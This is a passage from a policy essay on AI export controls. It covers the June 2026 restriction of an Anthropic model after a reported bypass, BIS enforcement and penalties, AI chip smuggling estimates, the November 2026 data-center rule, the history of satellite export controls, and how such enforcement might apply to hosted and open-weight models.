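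In the most dangerous cases, even 72 hours may be too long to wait. Congress could let officials impose a narrow restriction immediately, such as sending code-review requests to a weaker model, while the agency checks the claim. Officials could not order a shutdown until the agency had finished checking, unless attackers were already using the bypass.

Rasser also argues that the June process was open to capture, because a competitor's private report led to the shutdown. That competitor, Amazon, had mixed interests, since it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing. An independent check would have been useful whatever Amazon's motives were.

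### Whether a published standard has followed

Developers still seem to have no public standard for predicting when a bypass will lead to another letter. The executive order set an August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework but classified the process for benchmarking cyber skill. HSF Kramer found no published procedures or definitions as of late June. When members of Congress asked Kessler about clearer rules in July, he said he expected more rules on model releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

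In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House accord. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a self-regulatory plan based on internal controls and independent audits. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

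According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has since agreed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own standards, but the company wouldn't learn from this what BIS considers an unacceptable risk.

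Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a temporary standard using 0Y521, an existing holding category on the control list for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. BIS could define the models it is worried about by their technical properties, so that every developer faces the same threshold. It could keep the test questions secret but publish the kinds of ability it tests, how much a bypass must add to what existing tools can do before officials intervene, and what a developer must do to have a restriction lifted. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks covers part of this, though BIS would have to set the thresholds itself.

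## Enforcement: what export controls caught, missed and cost

In June 2026, officials examined one company's product before they acted, but normally they never see the product. An exporter decides for itself which control list entry covers its goods, checks the buyer, ships, and keeps the records for five years in case anyone asks for them. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on exporters being careful and honest, and then on officials finding the ones who weren't.

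### How officials find a breach

Officials can visit a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to see whether the company exists and still has the goods. BIS has recently made a little over a thousand of these end-use checks a year. The State Department runs a similar program, Blue Lantern, for military exports. Nearly a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 had unfavorable results, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials choose transactions that look risky, so this figure doesn't show how often military exports in general go astray.

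Much of the rest comes from companies that report themselves. In less serious cases, BIS's guidelines set the starting penalty at no more than half the transaction's value if the company disclosed the violation, and up to the full value if it didn't. Since 2024, deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant violation has also counted against the company.

Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* lists the maximum civil fine as about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, compared with up to $1.2 million for military exports. Civil fines require no proof of intent, but a willful violation is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which may hurt it more than either fine.

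The Commerce Department (2026) told Congress in February that the financial penalties were too small to deter violators. Arithmetic supports this for large sales. A company that makes a 30% profit on an illegal $10 million sale gains $3 million and risks a $20 million fine, so the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above 15%. The threat of prison adds a deterrent for the people who sign the papers, but prosecutors have to prove willfulness and sometimes have to extradite the defendant.

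BIS is a small agency for this work. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found no long-term plan for how many people the bureau needs. For fiscal 2026, BIS (2025) requested $239 million for its defense-related work, about double the 2024 figure, though that covers license reviews as well as enforcement. More money doesn't immediately produce experienced staff, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes significant turnover and slower licensing between the start of 2025 and mid-2026.

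Penalties have risen much faster than staffing. The enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* puts penalties for calendar 2025 at about $324 million. These totals are a poor measure of how many violations officials miss, because a few large cases can dominate them. In July 2025, for example, the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that had bought under another name.

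### A locked-down buyer and a misdescribed sensor

The Cadence case depended on who the buyer was. The case of Wind River Systems, an Intel subsidiary, also depended on a function inside the product. Wind River sold an operating system for devices such as network equipment, and it contained controlled encryption. Most businesses abroad could buy it without a license, but many foreign governments couldn't.

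Between 2008 and 2011, Wind River made 55 exports, worth about $2.9 million, to government customers in places such as China, Russia and Israel, and to Chinese organizations on a US blacklist. The company found the problem, reported itself, and in 2014 agreed to pay $750,000. The maximum penalty at the time was at least $250,000 per export, or at least $13.75 million for all 55, so the company paid about 5% of what it could have owed.

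Wind River could have obeyed the rule because it knew what its software contained and could have looked up its customers. A developer that sells a model through negotiated contracts is in much the same position, unlike one that lets anybody sign up with an email address.

In 2021 the thermal camera maker Flir agreed to pay $307,922 to settle charges that it had given officials inaccurate or incomplete information while seeking a less restrictive export classification for a new heat sensor small enough for ordinary commercial products. An AI developer could be similarly tempted to misdescribe its training records, so a regulator would need to be able to penalize misdescribing a model even if nobody misuses it.

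### Where the AI chips went

AI chips are the best recent test of enforcement because they are valuable, the government cares a great deal about them, and outsiders have tried to estimate how many were smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers got between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100). The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. The rest is an inference about undetected smuggling, so the low end is much better supported than the high end.

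Trade statistics also suggest a large leak. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that China records importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its first destination. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no license. But the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs.

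*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes the pattern that the individual cases follow, in which a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has any clear use for. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm in that case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so anyone in the sales chain could have asked where the firm planned to run them.

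Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 through November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia's two counts were very different even though the chips are physical goods, the manufacturer cooperated and a government had requested the audit. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the licenses that the US began granting.

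Much of Megaspeed's business was legal. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally allowed as long as the chips' owner wasn't headquartered in China. Even that condition came into doubt in May 2025, when the Commerce Department's announcement that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule created an opening for sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The department closed that opening about a year later but didn't require data centers to stop using the chips they had already received.

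### What the November rule closed

The November 2026 rule targeted the rental business by requiring a license for large overseas data centers with Chinese customers. The requirement still applies after the chips are first sold, so if a data center in Malaysia starts with local customers and later takes on a big Chinese one, its owner needs a license for the change. Morrison Foerster adds that the new control has no de minimis level, so installing the chips in a foreign-made server doesn't avoid it.

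| How a Chinese company gets computing power | Position under the November rule |
|---|---|
| Rents a large cluster in Malaysia | The supplier needs a license |
| Rents a cluster below the limit, with no links to others | No license under the new control |
| Runs a shopping site's recommendation system on overseas chips | Exempt from the new control |
| Uses a data center in the United States from abroad | Still lawful |
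| Buys smuggled chips in China | Already unlawful; five likely transit countries now need licenses |

The limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for a year, that many chips would perform nearly 10²⁵ operations, about the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A company could therefore spend a year training a capable model below the limit, though its rivals would probably have a better one by then.

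A company could also rent from several providers. Members of a working group at IST pointed out that if a company can split a job among ten clusters, officials may need a threshold ten times lower to catch it. Providers would then have to compare payment details, timing and behavior across many more accounts, most of which belong to universities and ordinary businesses. The rule's treatment of linked data centers addresses the easier version of this problem, but it doesn't help if each provider knows only about its own small share of the job.

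Export rules don't cover remote use of chips in American data centers because nothing crosses a border, even though those chips are within easy reach of US officials. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS authority over this use, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

Suppliers reacted quickly to the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. This is some evidence that the rule changes what companies do, but it may also be delaying servers for data centers with no Chinese customers.

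Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter controls. That makes sense because Malaysian officials can inspect a Malaysian warehouse far more easily than Nvidia or BIS can. BIS must now enforce the rule, but according to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

### What the satellite controls cost

American export controls on commercial satellites are the usual example of a control that hurt the country imposing it. In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American companies helped to investigate. Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles, so it moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the munitions list, effective March 1999. Satellites that relayed television programs, and their parts, then came under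 the same rules as weapons.

According to the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63% in the three years before the change to about 42% in the years after it. The industry blamed the controls. In a later Commerce Department survey, space companies estimated that export controls had cost them between $1 billion and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012.

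The timing fits, but the telecommunications crash also cut orders sharply after 2000, and European manufacturers had become better competitors. The market is also very small. If customers order 20 similar satellites a year, a fall from 63% to 42% is about four satellites, and a single large customer could account for most of that. In the survey, companies were estimating their own losses from a rule they wanted the government to change. The controls probably caused some of the decline, but nobody has convincingly shown how much.

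There is better evidence that the controls changed what foreign companies built. The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, with no parts from the munitions list, so that customers could launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket. Nobody would have designed a satellite that way without the rule. American component makers lost those sales even when their parts had little military value.

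At least some of the satellites weren't ITAR-free after all. Aeroflex, an American electronics company, had classified radiation-resistant chips as civilian when the State Department considered them military, and some of its parts ended up in Chinese satellites. Aeroflex reported some of the violations itself, and in 2013 it agreed to an $8 million penalty. Thales Alenia blamed its American suppliers for the wrong classifications and dropped the ITAR-free line. Its engineers had tried to avoid controlled parts, but they had to rely on what the suppliers told them, just as the payroll company would have to rely on the developer of its model.

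Congress changed the law in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014. The effective ban on sending them to China remained, and foreign satellites going there still fell under American export controls if they contained any amount of certain American space parts.

### When foreigners sell the same thing

The legal term for what the satellite makers complained about is "foreign availability." Under the EAR, it exists when an item from a non-American source is comparable in quality to the controlled one and is "available-in-fact" to the country concerned in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. A company can submit evidence of this to BIS and ask it to drop the control or grant a license.

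Good evidence doesn't guarantee success. The procedure covers only controls the government imposes for national security reasons, and the president can keep a control anyway while officials try to persuade the supplying country to adopt its own. The White House order of 1996 made clear that officials didn't have to loosen encryption controls because of foreign competition.

A model with published weights meets two parts of the definition almost automatically, because anyone with an internet connection can get the file and the supply never runs out. The dispute would be entirely about quality, which depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable did in Amazon's report, but even its successor, Kimi K3, fell far short of the best closed models in the Chrome tests. Here too, the comparison should cover only the dangerous ability.

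### What would carry over to models

Chip smuggling leaves physical evidence. Fifty thousand chips fill more than 6,000 eight-chip servers, which have to cross borders, sit in warehouses and draw power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which someone could carry in a pocket or send over a fast connection in about 15 minutes. No customs office would record the transfer, and the developer might not notice it because it would still have its own copy.

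An end-use check would also prove little. An inspector who visits a company in Brazil can count the servers it bought and see that none are missing. If the company received a copy of a model's weights, the inspector can confirm that the file is there but can't rule out other copies. Chip makers are working on location checks that show where a chip is operating, to within a few hundred miles according to IST. Those checks might help officials find missing hardware, but they wouldn't reveal which model it was running.

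Hosted models are much easier to supervise than chips or copies. A developer can check its logs to see which account asked for an exploit, when, and what the model answered, while Nvidia learns less than this about how a chip is used. The developer can also close the account, whereas Nvidia's location software can't switch off a chip. However, logs are useful only if the developer keeps them, and they don't identify the person behind an account. Chinese users have already reached American cloud services through intermediaries that hid their identities.

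Voluntary disclosure would suit hosted models well. A developer that searches its logs for attacks that got past its classifiers will probably find some, and a rule that fined it for each discovery would discourage it from looking. Halving the fine when a developer reports itself would help only a little if it could expect to pay nothing by not looking. A better rule would excuse a developer that reports a failure promptly and fixes it, and keep the heavy penalties for one that hid the failure or didn't keep the records needed to find it.

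The export penalties would need changing because they would have little to do with the damage done. The maximum for each violation is about $374,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Twice the value of a $20 subscription is $40, so the fixed maximum would apply. If officials counted each forbidden answer as a violation, 1,000 answers to one customer who had paid $20 could cost the developer $374 million. For published weights that are free to download, the transaction value would be zero, and the number of violations would depend on whether officials counted the posting once or every download separately.

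### Whether delay is worth the cost

Reinsch, who ran export administration in the 1990s, argues in a CSIS column that strict and loose controls both fail. Strict controls cut off the revenue that companies need for their next products and encourage other countries to build substitutes, while loose controls eventually let the goods reach China and Russia. He also doesn't believe there is a permanent technical fix for the Anthropic models. He says that outpacing rivals has always been a better answer than hindering them.

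Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that denying China access may have helped it catch up. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They also note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after Anthropic's shutdown and advertised its borderless access.

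The figures show that customers have alternatives and use them, but they are weaker evidence that export controls created those alternatives. People who use a switching service are unusually willing to switch, and low prices would attract them anyway. Z.ai must also have trained its model before the shutdown, so the order could have affected how it marketed the model but not the model itself. The loss of trust is more plausible, since any foreign company that had built its product on Fable lost access overnight.

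The best reply to Reinsch is that a control, like a staged release, can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last. It can also be worthwhile without stopping all smuggling. If smugglers supplied a third of China's computing power, Chinese developers still had less than they would have had in an open market, though nobody knows how much less.

A delay helps only if people use the time, though. During the fifteen years of satellite controls, foreign manufacturers had time to improve, while American ones gained little. Software makers can use a delay to fix flaws, which leaves everyone safer even after attackers catch up. The equivalent work for knowledge of how to make a pathogen would be developing vaccines and better detection, and a few months might not be long enough to finish either.

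The benefit also ends sooner than the cost. Suppose a restriction prevents $5 million of expected damage a day and costs lawful users $2 million a day. After 90 days, the net gain is $270 million. If someone then publishes an equally dangerous model, the benefit falls to almost nothing, but lawful users still lose $2 million a day. If officials take another 135 days to lift the restriction, those losses cancel the entire gain. Congress and two departments took about fifteen years to undo the satellite controls.
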